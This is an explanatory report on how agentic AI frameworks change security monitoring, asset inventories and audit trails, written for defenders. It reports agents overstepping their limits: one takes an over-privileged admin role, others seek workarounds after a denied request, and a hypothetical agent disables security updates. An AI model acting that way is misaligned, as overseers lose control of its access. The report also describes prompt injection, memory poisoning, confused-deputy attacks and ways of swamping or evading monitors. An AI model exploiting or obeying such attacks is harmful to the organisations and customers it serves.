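# How agentic AI frameworks change security monitoring, asset inventories and audit trails

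## What stands between a user's request and an agent's action?

An agentic AI framework is software that surrounds a large language model and lets it act on other computer systems. It builds the model's prompts, runs the actions the model requests, stores memory and passes work between models. Together, the framework and model form an agent, a system in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. Customer support is a typical use. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Claude developer Anthropic, describes support agents that pull up order histories, issue refunds and update tickets.

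The framework stands between the user making a request and the system that carries it out, so it affects three established security practices. Security monitoring looks for attacks and misuse as they happen. An asset inventory lists the systems, software, identities and data that an organisation must protect. An audit trail lets someone establish afterwards what happened, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible. Organisations built these practices mostly around human users and programs whose steps a developer wrote in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses the steps as it works.

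Writers do not agree on what to call the surrounding software. Much of the 2026 research uses "harness", but *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) notes that the word can mean the whole product or only the part that coordinates the steps, and is sometimes confused with "framework". For security, the name matters less than the fact that this software runs the agent's actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reviews evidence that changing this software changes what the same model can do. A security team that knows only which model a company uses therefore does not know much about what the company's agent can do.

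### One request, step by step

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The user has to paste in the relevant facts and carry out each suggestion by hand, and the model infers whatever is missing. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, observed in September 2026 that such help can create more checking and coordination work than it saves.

A framework replaces manual pasting with a loop. It sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request for an action. If the model requests an action, the framework carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the framework reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

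*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. Suppose the customer has asked about a late order, and the employee types "please answer this customer" into the company's help-desk program.

The employee types a request into the help-desk window, which is the interface, and the framework adds a good deal to it before the model receives anything. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes an agent whose framework assembles a system prompt, meaning standing instructions, from a persona, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the machine it runs on, behavioural rules and descriptions of special skills. The model may therefore receive several pages of text along with the employee's four-word request. Anthropic warned in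 its guide that frameworks often hide these underlying prompts and responses from developers, which makes faults harder to trace.

The model's first reply is a tool call, a structured request that the framework executes. A tool is a function the agent uses to read from or act on something outside itself, and a call consists of the tool's name and its arguments. Here the name might be "look up customer" and the argument a customer number. The model only produces text in an agreed format, and ordinary code in the framework turns that text into a database query.

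That code may reach the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and use external tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host, which is the application that contains the agent, and a number of clients inside the host, each with its own server. An MCP server offers a set of tools, such as everything an agent may do with the customer database, and it can run on the same machine as the host or belong to another company. It is designed to receive only the context it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. The July version also removed sessions, so each request is now sent independently. The customer database's server therefore receives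 a request for one customer's file without the conversation that led to it.

When the first tool returns the customer's file, the framework adds it to the text. On the next round the model calls a second tool, which queries the delivery company's tracking service. A different organisation runs this outside service, keeps its own records and decides what the replies contain. The framework adds the service's reply to the same text as the employee's request and the customer's file.

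An agent's memory takes two forms. Short-term memory is the running text, which has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When the text grows too long, frameworks summarise or drop earlier parts, so the model may write the email from a summary of the customer's file. Long-term memory is a store that persists between sessions. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, note that agents usually search this store by similarity of meaning, whereas a conventional program would run a predefined query. A search for "late order, upset customer" could therefore return a note about a different customer's late order.

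The agent might now give the drafting to a sub-agent. *RocketSmith* (2026), a paper about manufacturing rockets with agents, defines a sub-agent as a child agent that the parent agent starts and that has its own context window, system prompt and subset of tools. When the sub-agent finishes, only a summary of its final response goes back into the parent's conversation. Some systems create sub-agents without a person asking for them, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 1 May 2026 with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document's short name, "Five Eyes guidance", comes from the intelligence alliance those countries form.

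Last, the model calls the email tool. Kim and colleagues distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something in the world. Every step before this one was retrieval. Whether anything checks the call before the message is sent depends on the framework. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the framework leaves all reasoning to the model and does not second-guess its outputs, though it does confine the tools to a sandbox, a restricted environment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists permission gates, verifier models, spending limits and audit traces as regular parts of the framework. Both descriptions fit real products, so an employee may approve the draft at one company while the email goes out without review at another.

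### Who fixes the sequence

A developer could write a conventional help-desk program to do the same job. It would fetch the order, get its status from the delivery company, put that status into a template and send the reply. The program might branch, for instance if no tracking number exists, but the developer would have written each branch, and a reviewer could read them all before the program runs.

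Putting a language model into such a program does not by itself change this. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if predefined code paths direct the model and the tools, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process and tool use. Kim and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree, running from a simple chatbot through fixed workflows that a developer defines to dynamic ones that the model defines. In their view, the main security consequence is that the more freely the model can set the sequence, the more easily someone else can redirect it, because text that the agent retrieves may influence what it does next. For example, a model may treat a sentence in a tracking reply as an instruction, where a conventional program would treat it as data. Security researchers call this problem prompt injection.

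An agent's sequence of tool calls can vary between runs of the same task even when nobody interferes. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs in all. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so every difference between runs came from the model. Yagubyan scored the similarity of two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from one. If one run looks up the customer, queries the delivery company and sends the email, and another skips the middle step, the lists differ by one edit in three and score 0.67. The average over all tasks and models was 0.87. The arguments matched less closely, with two runs sharing on average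 0.69 of the argument values that appeared in either of them at the same step. The final texts matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

So the models mostly called the same tools in the same order, but with different arguments. Vague requests widened the spread, to 0.79 for the order of tools and 0.52 for the arguments, and "please answer this customer" is a fairly vague request. Yagubyan regards the variation in arguments as benign because it did not predict whether a run succeeded. That holds for the test's measure of success, which covered whether the agent used the required tools, whether key arguments were valid and whether the answer addressed the request, but not whether a message contained too much information. For a disclosure, the arguments are what matter, since they include the record the agent looked up and the body of the email it sent.

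The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability over 24 months of releases had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes consistency between runs. They also note that varying action sequences complicate compliance auditing.

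Better models would remove only part of the variation in an agent's actions. The Five Eyes guidance gives three reasons why identical prompts can lead to different actions: randomness in the model, differences in what the context window holds, and changing inputs from the environment. Even a model with no randomness could act differently on Tuesday than on Monday because a line had been added to the customer's file.

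### What the three practices take for granted

Security monitoring starts with logs. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events within an organisation's systems and networks, and the draft of its *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) extends this to services and cloud environments. A large organisation has thousands of log sources, more than anyone could read. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers the logs in one place, applies rules and filters, and alerts the security team when something looks wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) stresses how much human preparation this takes. Staff have to choose which logs to collect and develop a threat model, an account of what could go wrong, to define which events should trigger an alert. If they choose badly, false alarms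 overwhelm the team or real incidents go unnoticed.

The rules work best when normal activity follows a repeatable path, because departures then stand out. The help-desk program follows such a path, but the agent has at most a usual one. Its departures are harder to spot because looking up a customer, querying a delivery company and sending an email are all things it is supposed to do.

An asset inventory lists what a team has to protect and monitor. A team cannot patch a server or revoke a password that it does not know about. For agents, the Five Eyes guidance recommends keeping a trusted registry, periodically comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent not listed. This approach relies on the parts of a system changing slowly enough for a list to keep up. But a sub-agent may exist only for the minutes it takes to draft an email. MCP also lets a client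 retrieve a server's list of available tools at run time, and lets the server notify the client when that list changes.

One definition of *audit trail* in NIST's glossary is a record of who accessed a system and what operations "the user" performed in a given period. Another is a chronological record from which someone can reconstruct the activities that led to an event. The first definition assumes a known actor, usually a person with an account. In the example, the email is sent on behalf of an employee who chose neither its wording nor the records it was based on. A draft NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists as an open question how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation.

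The older practices are still useful. The Five Eyes agencies insist that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many ordinary threats, and they advise organisations to manage them within existing security programmes. The customer database can still log its queries, and the mail server can still log its messages, but it is difficult to link those records to each other and to the request that led to them.

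### The next day

The next morning, the customer reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Nian and colleagues then ask three questions, which they argue cannot be answered with confidence for most agent systems now in use.

The same email could have several different causes. The model may have copied an internal note from the customer's file into the draft. It may have used a detail from another customer's case stored in memory, or mistaken text in the tracking service's reply for an instruction. The fault could also have occurred in the sub-agent, whose intermediate steps the parent agent never received.

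The agent had permission to read the file and to send email, and it used both permissions as intended. But it may not have been allowed to email this part of the file to this recipient. The company may have a rule about that, or may have assumed that its staff would know not to do this.

Nian and colleagues trace responsibility from user to agent to skill (a packaged capability the agent can load) to tool to service. In this case, the chain starts with an employee who typed four words. It then runs through a framework, a model and an MCP server, which three different companies may have supplied, and ends at a delivery firm that may not know an agent was involved.

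## How do these layers change a threat model?

The disclosure in the help-desk example might have been an accident or an attack. Security teams try to anticipate such possibilities before a system goes live, and they record the result in a threat model. It lists the assets worth protecting, the trust boundaries, the possible attackers, and how each attacker could reach an asset. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests cross between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust, such as the connection between a company's program and an outside service.

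The exercise is short for the conventional help-desk program. The assets are the customer records and the company's ability to send email in its own name. One boundary lies between the program and the delivery company's tracking service. An attacker who took over that service could send a false delivery date, and the program would paste it into its template. But unless the code has a bug, no reply from the tracking service could make the program open another customer's file, because the developer never wrote that step. Many teams also check each boundary against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

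If an agent takes over the job, the assets and boundaries on the diagram look much the same, but there are many more paths. The tracking service's reply is added to the text the model uses to choose its next tool call, so there is a path from that service to every tool the agent can use.

### Text that acts as an instruction

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) traces prompt injection to May 2022, when researchers at the company Preamble told OpenAI that commands hidden in a prompt, or in outside content, could make GPT-3 ignore its safety instructions. Preamble first called the problem "command injection" because it resembled SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model receives both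 in one stream of text and has to infer which is which.

Kim and colleagues sort attacks by how much access the attacker needs. In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of what the user submits. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no direct access to the agent and only plants text in a web page or document that the agent may later retrieve. Kim and colleagues call this outside attacker the most constrained type they consider, yet highly realistic. Anyone who can write something the help-desk agent might read, including a customer, is therefore a possible attacker.

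In the EchoLeak case, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, an outsider could send a single email that caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to leak data to them without any action by the user.

Text can be harmful without containing an instruction. Kim and colleagues treat malicious data injection as a separate attack route and give the example of an attacker who supplies the value for a sensitive financial parameter. The agent then does what its user asked, but with the wrong number, and a filter that searches retrieved text for hidden commands would find nothing.

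Tool descriptions give attackers another way to influence an agent. The agent's model reads them to choose a tool, so their wording can affect which tool it calls. In conventional software, a function's documentation has no effect on when the program calls it. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's name or description, but persuasive wording may be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard description format that avoids such language.

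### Influence that lasts and spreads

Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that most current controls are designed for AI systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or under human supervision. An agent with long-term memory doesn't meet the first condition, because text that someone plants in its memory on Monday can shape an email to a different customer on Thursday.

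Narajala and Narayan (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe how such an error can reinforce itself. If someone plants a false exception to a security rule in an agent's knowledge base, the agent can wrongly classify an unauthorised access as permitted and log that conclusion. It can later retrieve its own log entry as evidence that such access is normal. They rate the difficulty of detecting this as "extreme", meaning that the attack looks like normal operation unless someone does specialised analysis.

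Researchers disagree about who could carry out such an attack. Kim and colleagues count memory poisoning among the attacks open to insiders who can already reach the agent's components, and consider such access less practical. But Nguyen and colleagues cite the MINJA attack, which needed only ordinary queries. It got malicious content into memory in more than 95% of attempts and achieved its final aim in 70%. If deployed products behave the same way, a threat model should treat memory as writable by any user.

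Agents also tend to trust each other. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which direct prompt injection had a success rate of 41.2%, compared with 82.4% for attacks that passed through another agent. Models that refused a harmful command from a person sometimes carried it out when it came from another agent. These results suggest drawing a trust boundary between a parent agent and its sub-agent, even when both run on the same machine. Conventional diagrams often treat everything inside the company as one trusted zone.

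The number of these paths depends on the agent's design. Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven scales: trust in inputs, sensitivity of accessible data, workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface. More flexibility on any scale makes the agent more useful but also gives attackers more opportunities. The help-desk agent reads outsiders' text, remembers across sessions and sends email. If the company removed its email tool and let it only write drafts, a poisoned tracking reply could still corrupt a draft, but the agent could no longer send it.

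### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The idea is decades older than language models, but it fits agents unusually well because they have broad privileges and take requests in ordinary language.

The Five Eyes agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical case. An organisation deploys an agent to handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's excessive privileges, which allow the attacker to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

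A conventional threat model would probably rank that tool low, because the tool itself can do little damage. But once the tool's output reaches the agent, the tool's importance depends on what the agent can do, which a team will miss if it scores each component by its own privileges.

The logs do not help much either. They accurately record that the procurement agent, an authorised identity, approved a payment, which is its job, but they do not show that the approval began with a compromised tool instead of a legitimate request. The agencies note that such legitimate-looking logs delay detection. The attacker did not have to steal the agent's credentials, so there is no stolen login to find.

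In a second invented case, the attack works without compromising any component. A company gives a patching agent write access across its file systems. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it in one sentence to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the insider is entitled to request that.

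Both cases are teaching examples, but the basic pattern has occurred in practice. Kim and colleagues list an incident in which attackers used prompt injection to reach private code repositories on GitHub.

### Five categories of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort agent risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires, as in the procurement case.
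- Design and configuration risks come from decisions at set-up, such as checking a permission when the agent starts and reusing the answer for every later request.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways their developers did not expect. An agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might disable security updates because they force reboots.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, through which one error can spread.
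- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which decision caused an outcome, for example after several agents have jointly handled a payment that turns out to be wrong.

The categories overlap a good deal. The agencies' example of a design risk is a support agent whose third-party scheduling component receives broad access at start-up and is later compromised, which is close to the procurement example. The five categories are more useful as questions to ask about one system than as a way to sort incidents.

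It also covers failures that have no attacker. An agent can disable security updates without anyone tricking it. A team that starts by listing attackers and tracing their paths would miss this failure, even though it leaves a machine unpatched, as an attacker would want.

### What each scheme counts

The agencies advise organisations to base their threat models on published risk taxonomies. Several now exist for agents, and they differ mainly in their unit of analysis.

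In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of common software weaknesses, published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. It lists ten kinds of failure: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust in agents, and rogue agents. In the launch announcement, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario tie six of the ten to named incidents, such as EchoLeak for goal hijack and a "meltdown" involving the coding platform Replit for rogue agents. The list is easy to use as a checklist, but a single attack can fall under several entries. The procurement case, for example, involves at least the supply chain and privilege abuse.

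MAESTRO, a framework from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven architectural layers so that analysts can look for threats in each. This suits a team that already has an architecture diagram. Nguyen and colleagues describe its use in analysing Google's protocol for communication between agents. That analysis produced concrete controls, such as digital signatures on the "cards" agents use to introduce themselves, but excluded weaknesses in the model itself. In 2025, Narajala and Narayan thought that MAESTRO addressed agents' specific problems more closely than older frameworks did, but that it was still at an early stage and lacked unified advice on defences.

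Their own scheme, ATFAA, starts from what an agent can do. It lists nine threats in five domains: reasoning, persistence over time, execution of actions, trust boundaries and governance. Each threat also has a STRIDE label, so a team can add it to an existing threat model. A companion scheme, SHIELD, offers six defences: segmentation, heuristic monitoring, integrity verification, escalation control, logging immutability and decentralised oversight.

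Two ATFAA threats concern monitoring and audit directly. In "oversight saturation", an attacker generates so many trivial alerts and review requests that staff overlook the harmful action among them. In "governance evasion", an attacker spreads an operation across several agents, or keeps each step below the level that would trigger an alert, so that nobody can attribute it afterwards. Because attackers can target monitoring systems, a threat model should list those systems as assets. Seven security and AI specialists reviewed the scheme, but Narajala and Narayan describe it as mainly theoretical, without extensive testing against live systems. They based their ratings of likelihood and detectability on judgement rather than measurement.

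MITRE ATLAS organises attacks by technique. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attacks on ordinary IT systems. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE keeps changing the catalogue. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 version, which also introduced a rating of how much evidence supports each technique. MITRE added new techniques aimed at agents the same month. Zenity, an agent security company that worked on them with MITRE, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in that first batch. Vectra AI's undated guide, *MITRE ATLAS explained*, gives totals of 16 tactics and 84 techniques.

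A catalogue of techniques is useful for reconstructing attacks. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to its ATLAS catalogue and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers depend on. Blocking one can cut off many attack paths at once. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes traditional security models as still essential and ATLAS as an addition to them.

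| Scheme | Unit of analysis | Size | The procurement case in its terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Kind of failure | 10 entries | Supply chain vulnerability, then privilege abuse |
| MAESTRO | Architectural layer | 7 layers | A weakness in one layer that affects others |
| ATFAA | Agent capability under attack | 9 threats in 5 domains | Unauthorised action execution |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | 84 techniques, by Vectra AI's count | A chain of techniques, from compromising a tool to fraud |

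The Five Eyes agencies recommend both OWASP's work and ATLAS, but say that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models focus on model vulnerabilities and may miss attacks unique to agents. That seems a little harsh on ATLAS, which had included agent techniques for more than seven months when the guidance appeared. NIST is revising its own taxonomy. The draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is open for comment until 18 December.

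### Scoring the frameworks

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how much of the problem existing frameworks cover. They started with an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems and had a generative AI model propose threats for each component and connection. The model had to explain why each threat differed from those facing a single AI system without memory. It produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first expert review, and the final taxonomy had 193 items in nine categories.

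They then scored 16 frameworks on every item. A score of 1 meant minimal guidance, 2 meant moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 meant a direct and specific mitigation. A framework's "coverage" is the share of items on which it scored at least 2.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first at 65.3%. A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI and the combination of ATFAA and SHIELD tied for second at 62.2%. MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8%, and the lowest score was 6.2%. OWASP's figure amounts to 126 of the 193 items, but only 28 of those earned a 3, so even the leading framework mostly offers indirect help.

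Nguyen and colleagues say OWASP leads because it is the only framework in the comparison built specifically for agents, but ATFAA was also built for agents. Another likely reason is that the OWASP entry covers five documents, including a threat-modelling guide that uses MAESTRO, a set of security controls and the Top 10. The 65.3% figure therefore does not describe the Top 10 alone.

Non-determinism was the weakest category, averaging 1.231 across all frameworks. This is the variation between runs that Yagubyan measured, and most frameworks are written for systems that behave predictably. Data leakage, a concern for the help-desk company, was next weakest at 1.340. Every category averaged below 1.6. A 2023 framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, scored best on timing and monitoring because of its general IT controls, even though it does not mention prompt injection. On monitoring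 at least, the newer agent-specific documents had not yet overtaken ordinary security guidance.

On five items, no framework scored above 1. Three involve particular planning algorithms, and one involves exploiting efficiency limits. The last is a catch-all for "other" risks of trust between agents, which no document could address specifically.

The ranking deserves some caution. Every item counts equally, so a category's weight depends on how finely the researchers divided it. Non-determinism has 34 items and injection has seven, or under 4% of the total, although injection also appears within other categories. The researchers scored the spring 2025 version of ATLAS, which predates its agent techniques. According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any single category. That cannot be right, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover at least that share of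 some category. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the items are plausible threats, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

### Failures between components

These schemes all give a team a list to work through. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that lists of component flaws are not enough, because the risks in agent systems often come from interactions. Their example has separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution. A small coordination flaw makes the agents repeatedly replan and hand over vague subtasks until computing resources run short. Some steps fail, an agent fills the gap with invented output, and the next agent accepts it as true. In this degraded state, one agent picks a malicious tool, which compromises another agent. The agencies stress that no single bug explains the outcome.

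They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that works backwards from the losses an organisation wants to prevent. The analyst first names a loss, such as a customer's data reaching the wrong person, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to it. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to take it, to omit it, to take it at the wrong moment, or to stop it too early or too late. Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that could produce those unsafe actions.

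In the help-desk example, "send the email" is unsafe if the draft contains an internal note. The parent agent might send it anyway because the sub-agent returned only a summary that left out where the text came from. The sub-agent wrote a draft as instructed, the parent sent it as instructed, and the mail server worked. A component-by-component review could approve all three and miss the problem, whereas an analyst using STPA would ask what feedback the parent agent lacked. STPA-Sec, a variant, applies the method to security, and a related method, CAST, is used to investigate incidents.

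The agencies support their recommendation with reasoning and cite no trial of STPA on an agent system. Kim and colleagues reviewed 128 papers on attacks and defences and likewise concluded that defending components one at a time will not be enough, but they did not test STPA either. The best experimental support for looking at interactions is probably that attacks that came through another agent succeeded 82.4% of the time, about twice the rate for direct injection. Testing each model only with direct commands would therefore have underestimated the danger. This result does not show that STPA finds more interactions than another method would.

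Lists have the advantage of drawing on real incidents, but the record is uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name incidents for six of OWASP's ten entries, and Nguyen and colleagues add examples for two more, identity abuse and insecure communication between agents. Neither group names an incident for the remaining two, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust, which are both failures of interaction. Such incidents may be rare so far, or investigators may have trouble recognising them when each component keeps a separate log. The March comparison does not show whether using a particular document helps a team find more flaws, because its scores measure what the document covers.

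STPA is also hard to apply to agents in practice because it depends on a diagram of the control structure, which changes whenever an agent starts a sub-agent or connects to a new tool. The agencies discuss STPA in their chapter on future risks. For threat modelling, they refer organisations deploying an agent now to OWASP and ATLAS.

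## Which conventional security controls still work, and which fail?

Once a threat model shows where an attack or accident could start, a team needs controls to stop it, and most companies already have plenty. Appendix A of the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies lists measures an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent. Almost everything on the list predates agents: strong authentication, encryption, minimal access, credentials that expire, checks on third-party code, and an incident response plan that staff regularly test. A newer item is the use of designs transparent enough to reveal signs of deception. The requirement to use only components that their owner fully understands, including any processes they may trigger, is hard to follow literally because nobody understands a language model that well.

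Ten common preventive controls vary in how well they suit agents:

| Control | What it does | Verdict for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation | Limits which machines can connect to each other | Carries over | The network blocks a connection whatever the agent's reason for it |
| Sandboxing | Runs a program in a restricted environment | Carries over, at a cost | It limits damage, but someone has to configure each new capability |
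| Short-lived credentials | Make keys and tokens expire quickly | Carry over | A stolen key soon stops working |
| Least privilege | Grants only the access a job requires | Works if changed | Access has to fit the current task, not everything the agent might ever do |
| Permission checks | Allow or deny a request according to rules | Work if changed | Each call needs a fresh check that considers who asked and why |
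| Data-loss prevention | Searches outgoing data for sensitive content | Works if changed | It finds known strings but misses rephrased information |
| Code scanning | Searches source code for dangerous patterns | Works if changed | General rules miss most flaws in agent software |
| Change control | Requires a review before a change goes live | Works if changed | It has to cover prompts, tool descriptions and memory as well as code |
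| Input filtering | Rejects harmful input | Fails as a barrier | Attackers can reword an instruction until it passes |
| Human approval | Has a person confirm each action | Fails as a routine check | People stop reading the requests |

### Limits outside the model

Network segmentation works on an agent as it does on any other program. If the network blocks the help-desk agent's machine from the payroll server, instructions in a customer's email cannot give the agent access. Segmentation protects less when an agent has tools on both sides of a boundary. An attacker who plants text in a tracking reply needs no network route to the customer database, because the agent already has one.

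Sandboxing also works regardless of the model's output. Anthropic found that it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use of Claude Code, its programming agent, because the agent could work freely within set limits. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. Lazer and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the research they surveyed. They add that most evaluations cover isolated agents on short tasks, while deployed agents run long workflows on infrastructure that several users share. A sandbox also needs openings for the agent to be useful, such as the help-desk agent's email tool.

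Short-lived credentials protect against theft, but not against confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker tricks an agent into misusing its access. Agents prove their identity to services with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal more easily if an organisation never changes them or shares one among several agents. Appendix A recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. In the procurement case, however, the attacker misused an agent whose credentials were valid, so the attack would have worked even if they had just been issued.

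### Permission for which task, and for whom?

The Five Eyes agencies say strict adherence to least privilege is critical for agents. Their two examples of designs that violate it are a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

A developer can list every database query that the conventional help-desk program makes, but whoever sets an agent's permissions has to allow for every call it might reasonably need. A single request requires only one customer's file, but the help-desk agent may need any customer's file over a week, so a permanent grant covers all of them. Appendix A recommends setting privileges for each sub-task and revoking them as soon as it ends. An agent with access to only one customer's file could not open a second, even if an attacker had planted an instruction to do so in its memory.

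Something other than the agent should decide what access each task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it.

Permission checks have a related timing problem. Programs often store the result of a check to save time, which is fairly safe if their steps never change. In one of the Five Eyes agencies' scenarios, a company's agent sorts customer support tickets and calls internal tools to look up accounts. The company adds another supplier's scheduling component without a thorough privilege review and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the stored decisions, the attacker can use sensitive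 account-management functions that should have required a new check for each request. Poor segmentation then lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Repeating the check at every call would not have stopped the same calls if the rules still gave the scheduling component broad access. The check also needs context, such as which ticket the agent is working on and whether scheduling has any reason to touch account settings. The agencies recommend a central decision point that verifies identity and authorisation for each request.

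Even that control would not have stopped the patching agent from deleting the company's firewall logs if it had checked only the agent and not the insider who made the request. There is also no settled way to carry a requester's identity through a chain of agents. Even if the requester is checked, the agent can still misinterpret an ambiguous request. An administrator authorized to manage logs might have made the same request to "clean up" the logs, meaning to have the old ones archived, and lost them all.

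The agencies recommend two simpler protections. Any request to delete logs should be held until a person has reviewed it, and agents should run in enclaves that have no write access to logs, much as administrators have long kept logs on servers that the monitored machines cannot alter. An agent in such an enclave cannot delete the logs even if it accepts the insider's request.

Other mistakes are harder to block this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that an agent can respect its permissions and still do more than the user intended, and that agents look for alternative paths after someone denies a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that judging an action may require information from outside it. The help-desk agent is allowed to read an internal note and to send email,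 but combining the two breaks the company's rule, so a check on the email call alone could miss the violation. Some proposed gateways try to solve this by considering the agent's earlier steps.

### Filters on the way in and out

Conventional input filtering works because a program is designed to take a particular kind of input. For example, a help-desk program that takes tracking numbers can reject anything that isn't in the right format. An agent has to accept ordinary prose, which can include malicious instructions. A filter can only estimate from the wording which text is harmful, and attackers can keep changing the wording.

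*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a language model reworks to get past them, whereas most published tests use a fixed set of handwritten attacks. PIGuard, a purpose-built injection filter, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Some other defences still gave protection, especially those that constrain the system around the model. Attacks also tended to succeed considerably more often when the user's request was vague, as the help-desk employee's is.

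Attacks succeed much less often against newer models than against GPT-4o-mini, which is an old model. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs in 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 when Claude Code screened incoming text and checked each action. These safeguards account for little of that result, because the average success rate without them was only 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic review switched on, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded. But the attacks were designed to target an older Claude model and did not adapt to the models under test, so the evaluation does not show how often a persistent attacker would succeed against the newer models.

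The Five Eyes agencies recommend injection filters but say that input controls can "partially mitigate" the risks. That seems about right. A filter reduces the number of attacks that reach the model, and the other controls have to be designed on the assumption that some will get through.

Data-loss prevention has done better in tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Across more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary application code, which examined each response before the user received it and let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

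That attacker was after secrets the testers had planted, so the testers could tell the filter what to look for. This is harder for the help-desk company because, although a card number has a recognisable format, an internal note saying that a customer is difficult does not, and the agent may paraphrase it. Data can also leave through the arguments of any tool call, such as a query to the delivery company, which a filter on outgoing email would not check.

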